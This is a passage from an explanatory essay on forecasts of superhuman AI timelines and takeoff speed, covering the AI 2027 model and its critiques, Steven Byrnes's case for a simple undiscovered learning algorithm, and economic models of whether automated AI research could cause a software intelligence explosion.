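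They then had to choose how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need and what shape the curve would have. Jurkovic's best guess for the horizon was 1.5 months and Lifland's was 10 years. Both thought the doublings might continue at a steady pace, but gave a 40–45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last. The table shows how much these choices matter if AI doesn't speed up research along the way, counting a year of work as 2,000 hours.

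| Time horizon required | Time needed with steady doublings | Time needed if each doubling is 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | Never | 45 months |

The faster curve reaches infinity in 45 months, around the end of 2028, wherever it starts. Solomonoff's equations use the same kind of mathematics. Once a forecaster has chosen that curve, the difficulty of a superhuman coder's work hardly affects the forecast.

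In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the forecast. According to AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), the main objections were that many different curves fit METR's past measurements about equally well, and that Lifland and Jurkovic had given too much weight to one that bends sharply upward. titotal also found that the model fitted the past poorly when run backwards, and argued that nobody should base life decisions on a model with so little theory or data behind it.

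Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that many curves fit the past data, but decided that they should have given the faster curve even more weight. They argued that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon, which steady doublings would never reach. They added that very long tasks all require similar skills, so a 2,000-year project should be only slightly harder for an AI that can manage a 1,000-year one.

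The first argument shows that the curve must eventually bend upward if AI is to surpass people at tasks of every length. We can't tell from it whether the bend has begun or how sharp it will be, and the date depends on both. When Kokotajlo assumed steady doublings in a later model, the forecast for full automation of coding became five years later, 2034. With a doubling time of about four months, which fitted the most recent AI models, the date was 2030.

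titotal also found a mistake in how the program calculated the help that AI gives to research before the superhuman coder arrives. In one example, the multiplier rises from 1.1 to 8.5. Only the part above 1 comes from AI, so the program should have made that part grow geometrically, from 0.1 to 7.5. It applied the geometric rise to the whole multiplier instead, and halfway through it got 3.06 when the answer should have been 1.87. Fixing this moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by about nine months. The same mistake would hardly matter in the takeoff forecast, where the multiplier starts at 5.

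After further corrections, some suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, the median date for a superhuman coder under Lifland's assumptions moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The corrected model also did better when the authors ran it backwards with the faster curve, but they admitted this was luck, because they had not tried it before publication.

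Lifland replied that people can't make life decisions without assuming something about when AI will arrive. Someone who chooses law school, for example, is betting on a long career afterwards. titotal recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed, but added that such plans should also work if AI arrives soon.

### The December 2025 model

The April forecasts treated the start date and takeoff separately. At the end of December, the AI Futures Project replaced them with the AI Futures Model, which uses the same equations from the present day to superintelligence. A simulation has three stages:

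1. AI automates coding. The model extends METR's trend and adjusts it for changes in computing power, the number of researchers and the help that AI gives to research.
2. AI learns to choose research directions and experiments as well as the best human researcher. This takes less time if AI is already good at it when coding becomes automatic.
3. AI does all the research and improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

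Because the stages are joined, an assumption about AI help affects both when takeoff starts and how long it lasts. If AI is very good at speeding up research, coding automation comes sooner and takeoff is faster. Computing power also keeps growing throughout, whereas the April takeoff forecast held it fixed.

Kokotajlo doubted this link between early dates and fast takeoffs. Because of the compute overhang, a later start could lead to an extremely fast takeoff, especially if the first working methods use computing power very inefficiently.

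The new model put full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than the old one. With Lifland's median settings, the old time-horizon model had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 on the faster curve, or in September 2028 if the time horizon doubled at a steady rate. The new model predicted December 2031.

| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly about time horizons | About 1 year later |
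| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | About 2 years later |
| Slower growth in the company's computing power and staff | About 1 year later |
| Computing power for experiments counted as well as labour | About 1 year later |

The old model left out diminishing returns. If AI doubled the speed of research, software in the model improved twice as fast indefinitely. In reality, researchers use up the easier ideas sooner when they work faster, so part of the gain disappears. The model also overestimated how much AI would help before it could automate coding, and about half of that overestimate came from the mistake titotal found.

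Most of the delay therefore came from better modelling, and less from new evidence about AI progress. This makes the revised date more credible as a correction, but also shows that a few technical choices can easily move a forecast by several years.

The team also came to expect a slower takeoff. In the April forecast, each doubling of AI's effect on the speed of research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, with no extra computing power. If the first doubling took a year, any number of doublings would fit into about three years and four months. In the December model, the median was 1.2 times as long, counting only improvements in AI's choice of experiments. At that rate, ten doublings would take about 26 years if the first took a year.

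In practice, growing computing power and better coding would make progress faster than this. The model still gave a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the median in the April forecast. In some simulations, takeoff lasted only months.

Lifland expected a somewhat faster takeoff than the model projected, because the model left out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Lifland put the chance of superintelligence within one year of full coding automation at 30%, and within three years at 60%, compared with 26% and 43% in the model.

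### The most likely year and the median

Newspapers described the new model as a large retreat from a prediction that superhuman AI would arrive in 2027. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project responded in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that it had never been confident about 2027 and that some articles had compared two different kinds of date.

The mode is the most likely year for an event, while the median is the date by which there is a 50% chance that it has happened. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance of happening in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, with the remaining 43% spread over later years or never. The mode is 2027, but the chances add up to only 48% by the end of 2029, so the median falls in 2030. If a reporter compared this forecaster's mode with another forecaster's median of 2030, the forecasters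 would seem to disagree by three years when they might agree completely.

In April 2025, the team's most likely year was 2027, but Kokotajlo's median was already 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described the story as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning only about a fifth of possible outcomes would be faster. Some newspapers attributed a date to Kokotajlo that the model's website had calculated from Lifland's settings.

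The change from median to median is smaller. The dates below are for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Forecaster | Median in April 2025 | Median in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 |

The delays of 2025 reversed only a small part of both forecasters' earlier shift toward shorter timelines. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018 and 2030 by late 2020, while Lifland's was 2060 in 2021. By mid-2026, the team's dates had moved slightly earlier again, according to the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*.

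## 2025: the case that a small team could find a simple algorithm

By 2025 most people working on AI safety expected superhuman AI to come from large companies making language models bigger and better. That June, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argued for something much closer to Yudkowsky's old picture of a small project that suddenly pulls ahead. Byrnes thinks there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that a small group could find it and run it on modest hardware.

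Such an AI would be simple in both the weak and the strong sense, because its learning method would be short and it would need only a small team and a cheap machine. Language models share only the short learning method.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It consists of about 100 million repeating units with a similar structure, and Byrnes thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, starting from random settings. The instructions for building the brain and the rest of the body have to fit into about 25,000 genes. Yet people invented farming, science and rockets using this same brain design, unchanged. Some algorithm can therefore do these things, and neuroscientists don't yet know what it is.

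The brain proves that human-level intelligence can run on something the size of a brain, but it is weaker evidence that the algorithm is simple. The human genome holds roughly 750 megabytes, which leaves room for a good deal of complexity. One commenter found it incoherent to cite the brain as evidence for a core simpler than language models, since the brain is much messier than they are. Another, who had built models of deeper brain regions, thought that the cortex does roughly what language models do and that language models lack the deeper regions.

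### Byrnes's numbers

| Quantity | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| Time until the method arrives | Probably 5 to 25 years from 2025 |
| Computing power needed for training | A thousandth of what the largest language models used in 2022 |
| Hardware for one AI at human level and speed | About one gaming graphics card |
| Training time, from random settings to adult human level | A couple of weeks |
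| Research needed between the first impressive results and superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Time from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence | 0 to 2 years |

The start date is therefore uncertain by 20 years, but takeoff lasts two years at most. Fifteen researchers could do 30 person-years of work in that time. Byrnes contrasted this with *AI 2027*, which he read as requiring millions of person-years for the same stretch. At the low end, an AI might go from unremarkable to superintelligent in a single training run, within about a week.

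Byrnes admitted that he was guessing about the arrival date. He didn't rule out 2030, because only five years separated the first GPT-type language models from GPT-4. He doubted that anyone would succeed sooner, because researchers seemed so far from an answer.

### Why people would matter little in the last stretch

People supply nearly all the effort before the method works, and Byrnes expects this stage to be hard. He thinks little remains to be done afterwards, because any obstacle to superintelligence would already have kept the AI from doing impressive work.

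Byrnes compares his AI to AlphaZero, which had to start from random play but needed only more training to get from skilled human play to far beyond it. Language models reach roughly human level by imitating human writing, and it is unclear how to take them much further. Byrnes's AI would also read what people had written, but it would have to work things out for itself, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they created a new sign language with no grammatical language to copy.

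Once the method works, developers need no new ideas to add more artificial neurons, run the AI faster, or make copies that share what they learn. Byrnes also expects the AI to learn each job itself, as a person learns to run a restaurant, without developers preparing it. To teach a language model that job, they might collect restaurant owners' emails or build a simulated restaurant.

In terms of Bostrom's fraction, Byrnes expects a fast takeoff because each gain requires little effort. His takeoff therefore doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement, though that could make it even faster. *AI 2027* expects gains to get much harder, but expects automated researchers to increase the effort by even more.

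This also changes a conclusion of Davidson's model, that a developer whose AI takes little compute to train might have too few chips to run many copies. If one copy can run on a gaming graphics card, the world already has enough chips for hundreds of millions of copies, though the team would still have to rent or steal those chips.

### Why nobody has found it yet

Byrnes argues that a much more powerful method could exist even though nobody in such a rich field has found it. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear many years after they become possible, but he lists exceptions such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also notes that researchers were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others found an elegant way to handle it.

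He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that was still open despite a million-dollar prize. It was finally proved in November 2026, after 167 years, with the help of a language model. The long delay supports Byrnes's point that great rewards don't guarantee a quick solution, but the language model's help fits less well with his low opinion of such models.

The exceptions show that a late discovery is possible, but they don't make one likely. Few people were trying to improve suitcases, and Christiano had explained DeepMind's big jump at Go the same way. So if language models have drawn most researchers away from the alternatives, as the AI researcher François Chollet has complained, Byrnes's case is stronger.

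Computing has also only recently become cheap enough for this kind of search. A commenter put a human lifetime's worth of computation at very roughly 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 by 2030. Small groups could then afford many attempts at that scale. Even so, the commenter thought this alone justified at most about a 25% chance of human-level AI within ten years.

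Language models might speed up the search too. The forum post *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026) predicts that they won't become transformative AI themselves but will help researchers find a better design, and gives a range of 2 to 10 years. Byrnes expects them to be useful research tools, but no more important to the discovery than earlier software.

### Whether a short algorithm still takes years of engineering

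Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, objected that language models have a simple core too. A 30-page guide could explain most of it, yet developers needed many years to get from that core to today's models.

Byrnes answered in February 2026, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, that developers had quickly come close to the limit of what the core algorithm could do. He estimated that improvements to the algorithm since 2018 had made training at most about ten times as efficient, a gain of roughly 30% a year. He attributed the rest of the progress to more computing power, better data, tuning for particular chips and new kinds of training.

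Part of his evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Earlier research had found that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach's team tested the main innovations on small models, the innovations accounted for less than a 10-fold gain.

Much of the difference exists because some improvements help more in larger training runs. Suppose a new network design is 5 times as efficient as the old one in a small run and 50 times as efficient in a huge one. A developer who adopts it and then only buys more chips will seem to have improved the algorithm tenfold.

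Byrnes checked his account against *nanochat*, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy. It matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, but cost $73 to train instead of about $43,000. Byrnes suggested that this 600-fold saving could be the product of a 6-fold saving from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from tuning the code to the chips and 8-fold from better data. He chose these factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. He also noted that he had never trained a language model.

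MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives much higher figures, but for a different quantity, which is how fast the computing power needed to match an existing AI ability falls. Its author expects it to fall about 20-fold in a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. At that rate, a thousandfold reduction would take a little over two years, compared with 26 years at Byrnes's 30% a year. If MIRI's figure is right and the trend lasts, abilities that now require a data centre could run on small machines fairly soon without any new method, but only after a large developer had achieved them.

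Small teams could also miss improvements that work best at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds that many past improvements were of this kind. A team with ten chips could try such an idea, see almost no benefit and drop it. Byrnes's method would have to show its advantage on a small machine.

His answer to Greenblatt is reasonable for the core algorithm. But language model developers spent years on the data and extra training that he sets aside. His AI can skip that work only if it learns as independently as he expects, which is the point in dispute.

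### Whether existing models would smooth the jump

Greenblatt also expected a weaker version of any new method to come first. Developers could combine it with language models, or train it partly by imitation, to get useful results early. It would probably run on a huge cluster at first, because early versions waste computing power. Greenblatt thought that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would use a much bigger machine to train an AI that automates large parts of AI research.

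Byrnes doubted that imitation would help. In his example, Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, and she might learn by asking what he means. A device in her brain that made her repeat Bob's words whenever the same situation came up would probably get in the way of her learning. Greenblatt replied that developers needn't copy the brain so strictly, and that people would probably learn better too if they could absorb as much text as a language model does.

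Another commenter argued that evolution works by small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that were each useful when they evolved. AI should then improve gradually as researchers add those parts. But researchers may not find the parts in the order evolution added them. Someone who copies a finished steam engine piece by piece may get nothing to move until the last piece is in place, even though engineers developed the steam engine in working stages.

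Byrnes challenged his critics to name a bottleneck that could keep an AI that already did impressive things from reaching superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. Greenblatt answered that the first version might be inefficient, needing a thousand times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning, and that closing this gap would take a while. He expected takeoff to last between six months and a few years, with some chance of a decade.

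Go gives a rough idea of how much more computing it might take to go beyond human level. Greenblatt estimated that going from a skilled Go player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much. In general, he expected slower gains near the top of the human range, about 1.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's abilities differ) for every tenfold increase in computing. By his definitions, going from skilled to strongly superhuman covers 5.5 standard deviations, so at that rate it would take about 40,000 times as much computing. A team whose AI reached skilled human level with ten chips would then need 400,000 chips to make it strongly superhuman in the same training time, unless the team also improved the algorithm. Many fast copies working together might still outperform people even if no single copy were strongly superhuman.

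### How fast it could learn

People take about 20 years to grow up, and a simple algorithm might also need a long time to learn. Byrnes expects a couple of weeks to be enough, because copies can gather experience in parallel and computers run faster than neurons. In the notes to his argument, he assumes a speed-up of at least a hundredfold. A hundredfold speed-up would cut 20 years to about ten weeks, so two weeks would require a speed-up of roughly 500 times.

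The AI would not know everything at that point. If someone asked it about cryptocurrency, it might have to spend a day reading and trying out code before it understood the subject better than any expert.

That is plausible for subjects it can learn from text or on a computer. It is less plausible where experience comes slowly, as in running a restaurant, although many copies could each run one and pool what they learn. Unlike AlphaZero, Byrnes's AI would have no fast simulator to practise in for most of the world.

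### Cannell on the limits of the brain

The AI researcher Jacob Cannell had argued in 2023 that a takeoff within hours or days was possible but unlikely, because evolution had already made brains very efficient. He was answering Yudkowsky, who thought the brain was about a million times less efficient than physics allows. By Cannell's figures, the brain performs about 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second at its synapses (the connections between neurons) on 10 watts. Doing the same on a millionth of the power would leave less than one electronvolt for each operation, which he considered too little for ordinary computing to work reliably. More exotic machines might manage it, but they would probably be huge, expensive or unable to run many useful programs.

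Cannell also thought that evolution had searched for better learning methods for hundreds of millions of years and kept arriving at similar ones. AI researchers had since rediscovered them as neural networks. He therefore thought it unlikely that a method thousands of times better remained undiscovered, and less likely with each year of smooth progress.

Cannell differs most concretely from Byrnes in his hardware estimate. He thought training a human-level AI would take 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Byrnes's figure is a thousandth of what GPT-4 used, which was about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so it comes to about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup>. The table assumes chips that perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second without ever waiting for data, so real training would be slower.

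| Estimate | Operations | Time on 10 chips | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 23 days | 33 minutes |
| Cannell, low | 10<sup>24</sup> | 3 years | 28 hours |
| Cannell, high | 10<sup>26</sup> | 320 years | 4 months |

If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups could train such an AI, so governments could not prevent it by watching data centres. Under Cannell's high estimate, only large organisations could train one.

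Byrnes's takeoff could still happen even if brains are efficient, because his AI needs only to learn about as well as a person and can then become superhuman by running faster and in many copies. Cannell's claim that today's neural networks already use the brain's methods is the part of his case that counts against Byrnes.

A commenter objected that if progress in intelligence is smooth and brains are already efficient, as Cannell argued, humans should not be so far ahead of chimpanzees. Cannell had already explained this lead in his original argument. In his account, the human brain is an ordinary primate brain, somewhat enlarged and trained for longer, and people pulled ahead because language let them accumulate knowledge. He thought that could happen only once.

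Others doubted that the human advance was a single event. People had fire, stone tools and probably language long before farming, and growth sped up again with industry. Language is also a poor way to pass on knowledge, since much of what a great scientist knows dies with them. An AI that could copy its whole mind would lose none of that knowledge, and this ability might be another advance of the same kind. The gap between humans and chimpanzees therefore weakens Cannell's case, but it supports a sudden advance from better sharing of knowledge at least as well as one from a better algorithm.

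### Language models after 2025

In 2025 Byrnes predicted that language models would never become superintelligent, whatever data, training or tools developers added. He said they were nowhere near being able, for example, to write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recommended Byrnes's writing and argued that businesses were getting little value from AI because it lacked abilities, not because adoption was slow.

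Byrnes also thought imitation naturally limited language models to existing human knowledge. This view has held up badly in mathematics. In July 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the mathematician Daniel Litt, who thought an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. A year later, an OpenAI model solved ten problems that had seen no progress on their main results for at least a decade (Willison, 2026), and the Riemann hypothesis followed that autumn.

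Language models have also become much better in unfamiliar situations. In the ARC-AGI-3 test, an AI has to explore a strange environment and work out its rules and the goal without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one step to the next.

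None of these results comes close to running a company for years. Byrnes had also by then argued a narrower version of his claim, in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (March 2026), that language models are good at using concepts from their training data but bad at inventing new ones and building on them. A proof can be new without requiring a new way of thinking, so the mathematical results don't show whether he is right.

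The narrower claim concerns continual learning, in which an AI goes on acquiring knowledge after its training. A person who studies a subject for months changes the connections in their brain. A language model in use normally has fixed weights, and can only add to the text it is working from. Byrnes proposed a test:

1. Train a language model on data with all traces of linear algebra removed.
2. Give it linear algebra textbooks to read, without changing its weights.
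3. Ask it difficult questions that go beyond the textbooks.

Byrnes predicted that it would fail. A model produces text one small piece at a time, and for each piece it passes all the text so far through a limited number of layers. To understand an advanced concept it must first understand simpler ones, and Byrnes thinks there are too few layers to do that from scratch every time. Notes wouldn't help, because the model would have to make sense of them from scratch too.

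One critic replied that a model could learn to write explanations suited to its own early layers, so that it could easily pick up each insight again. Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 when it kept its reasoning, which fits this reply, although the test requires nothing as deep as a new field of mathematics. The critic added that a model might automate AI research without passing Byrnes's test, since that work mostly uses existing concepts.

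Developers could also let the weights change. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that no leading model could learn this way, but researchers had begun to publish methods for it. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, whereas Patel thought the problem would take more than a few years to solve. Byrnes said such a solution would not contradict him, because the new learning would come from the added algorithm and not from imitation.

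### What would prove Byrnes wrong

Byrnes could be wrong about language models without being wrong about a simpler method, and vice versa. A language model that passed the linear algebra test with fixed weights would refute his narrower claim about language models, and one that founded and ran a large company alone would refute most of his broader one. Neither result would rule out a simpler, still undiscovered route to superintelligence. But if language models reached superintelligence first, the arrival of superhuman AI would no longer depend on a small team's discovery.

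The claim about a simpler method would be much less plausible if neuroscientists found that the cortex relies on thousands of specialised parts, or that it does much the same as a language model with similar resources. Years of failure would weaken the claim only slowly, because Byrnes allows until 2050 and thinks it could take even longer. The most direct confirmation would be a small system that learned a wide range of difficult skills from little data, but Byrnes expects superintelligence to follow very soon after.

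The small systems that exist so far fall far short of this. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program without a neural network that solves 13% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, an earlier reasoning test, for a few thousandths of a cent each. Two people built it with help from Anthropic's Claude. It shows that some kinds of reasoning can be very cheap, but its designers built in knowledge about the puzzles, and it does none of the open-ended learning Byrnes has in mind.

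In December 2026, Byrnes (2026) repeated his claim in *My AGI safety research* that the brain's learning algorithm is different from language models and more powerful. The year's results had not changed his mind, and little in them bears directly on the claim. His estimate of at most two years from obscurity to superintelligence is even harder to test in advance, because even if the method exists, it might need a large data centre or a decade of refinement.

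## 2025 and 2026: whether AI researchers alone could keep speeding up progress

Unlike Byrnes's forecast, most forecasts of a fast takeoff depend on recursive self-improvement. But each improvement is likely to be harder to find than the last. In 2025 and 2026, economists and AI researchers tried to estimate whether a growing workforce of AIs doing research could keep speeding up progress despite this, without more chips or people.

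In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) use an imaginary company to explain the problem. It has enough chips to run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. The next doubling takes more papers, but there are now two researchers to write them.

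| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | If each doubling takes 3 times as many papers | If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |

Progress continues at a constant pace if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last. It slows down if each doubling takes more than that, such as three times as many, and speeds up if each takes less. At 1.5 times as many, any number of doublings would fit into eight months.

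The returns to research effort, r, measure this as the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. In the example, r is about 0.6 when progress slows and 1.7 when it accelerates.

Progress could be fast for a while even with r below 1. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson compare this very roughly to the yearly improvement in leading AI at the time they wrote, though that improvement also relied on more and better chips. If r is 3 and the first doubling again takes a month, the next four take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

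### The growth model

Most of these estimates use an equation from the economist Charles Jones's work on technological progress:

dA/dt = δ L<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>1−β</sup>

The left side is how fast software improves. The symbols on the right mean the following:

- *A* is the level of software. When A doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers.
- *L* is the amount of research labour.
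- *δ* is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- *λ* measures how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5, they make it only 41% faster, because they duplicate one another's work.
- *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, the same researchers need twice as long for each 10% improvement once software is twice as good.

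If the number of human researchers stays fixed, L is constant and the percentage rate of improvement falls. Once AI does all the research, L grows with A. If C is the computing power that runs the AI researchers, then L = CA, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ C<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>.

Dividing by A gives the percentage pace of progress, g:

g = δ C<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>λ−β</sup>.

With C fixed, the pace rises as software improves only if λ is greater than β, which means the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, instead uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Both quantities equal 1 when λ equals β and exceed 1 when λ is greater, but their values usually differ. For example, if λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, the ratio is 1.2 and Ord's exponent is 1.05.

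The ratio shows whether progress accelerates, but how soon depends on the difference between λ and β. Whenever A grows by 1%, g grows by (λ − β)%, so

dg/dt = (λ − β) g².

Starting from a pace g₀, progress becomes ten times as fast after

0.9 ÷ ((λ − β) g₀) years.

For example, if λ = 1, β = 0.5, and software starts out tripling every year (g₀ ≈ 1.1), the pace in the equation is ten times as high after about 1.6 years and becomes infinite about two months later. If λ − β were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the tenfold increase would take more than eight years.

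The amount of computing power matters a great deal even though it stays fixed. In the same illustration, an AI with a hundredth of the chips would start at a hundredth of the pace, so the 1.6 years would become about 160. A simple AI with a method 100 times as efficient would make up for the missing labour, but its software would also count in the model as 100 times more advanced, with the easier ideas already used up, so the wait would still be about 16 years. The wait could be shorter if the new method opened up easy improvements of its own, as Byrnes would expect.

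### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, did this for three fields of AI, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates of r range from about 1.2 to 1.9.

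| Field | 90% interval for r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Language models | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1, and papers are a poor measure of effort. Counting only papers about language, for example, leaves out the computer vision research that produced residual connections, a technique modern language models rely on. Ho and Whitfill think including research from other fields would probably lower the measured growth in effort and so raise r.

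A second method used OpenAI's records from 2022 to 2025. Each year, its staff grew about 2.3-fold and its spending on computing about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of training language models improved about threefold. If computing gets two-thirds of the weight, research inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software improved slightly more slowly than that, so r is just under 1.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) used the estimates from the three fields to calculate how quickly progress could speed up. The paper's contributors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. The calculation uses the average estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and starts from software that doubles in efficiency every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before, and the pace increases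 tenfold in about 17 months. At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

That value of λ is suspicious. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but the theory behind the equation limits λ to 1 because researchers get in one another's way. With the paper's own figures, the formula above gives 15 months. With the same r, it gives 21 months if λ is 1 and almost three years if λ is 0.6, a value that other forecasters use. So people who agree about r can still disagree about the speed by a factor of two.

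Chan and colleagues note that the estimates come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so part of the progress attributed to research may have come from more chips. They add that the equation has mostly described economies that grow by a few percent a year. At the extreme, it implies that infinitely many researchers could make infinite progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time to run.

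### Three years of progress in one

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a version of this model to forecast how much progress AI researchers would make with a fixed stock of chips. They started with an estimate of r for computer vision and adjusted it in steps.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
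| Developers also improve AI after its main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't find easy ideas by moving to larger machines | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements run out before full automation | 1.2 |

Most of these steps are judgement calls that affect the result. Without the first adjustment, which doubles r, the calculation would give an r of about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r.

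Davidson and Houlden assumed that AI would replace each human researcher with 30 copies thinking 30 times as fast, which is 900 times as much labour. This may be cautious, since Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could supply the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's AI. Davidson and Houlden still expected software progress to become only about 8 times as fast at first, with a range of 2 to 32, because extra labour doesn't provide extra computing power for experiments.

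| Progress at the recent pace | Chance it takes a year or less | Chance it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

These figures count all AI progress, including gains from more computing power. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so making three years of progress in one year through software alone requires six years' worth of software improvement.

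An eightfold jump in the pace of software progress would by itself bring four years of progress in the first year, even if the pace never rose again, so the 60% is not the chance that progress keeps accelerating. Their range for r gives a separate probability, also about 60%, that progress accelerates after the jump. Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60% if hardware is fixed and people don't intervene.

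The forecast is for AI working alone and unconstrained, since people do none of the research and never pause it to check what is happening, though the AI still has a leading company's chips. It assumes that software could improve between a millionfold and 10<sup>16</sup>-fold before reaching its limits, which Davidson and Houlden call a massive uncertainty. They found *AI 2027* more aggressive than their own median forecast, but gave about a 20% chance that progress would be even faster than *AI 2027*'s median.

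### Whether experiments would run short of chips

AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas. A growing AI workforce could keep speeding up progress if labour can largely replace experiments, for example through better reasoning about which ones to run. But if each advance requires a fixed number of experiments, more labour would soon stop helping.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. At σ = 0, the inputs are useless without each other, like left and right shoes. Above 1, enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for computing and researchers from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing had become cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so they checked how much more computing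 per employee the companies had used in response.

They got opposite answers from two versions of the calculation. When they counted all research computing equally, σ was 2.58, so labour could replace computing fairly easily. In the other version, they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model. These experiments each needed more computing as models grew, and σ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

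If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that r exceed 1, but if σ is below 1, ideas must become easier to find as software improves, in which case human researchers could cause an explosion without AI. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, but it also lets the company train a more advanced model. If experiments have to keep up with the largest models, they must become more advanced too, so compute can still limit progress.

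Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, because they had that ratio only for OpenAI in 2024. When they measured computing prices differently, the higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold. Their results show that the answer depends heavily on the type of experiment needed, but are too weak to settle which type that is.

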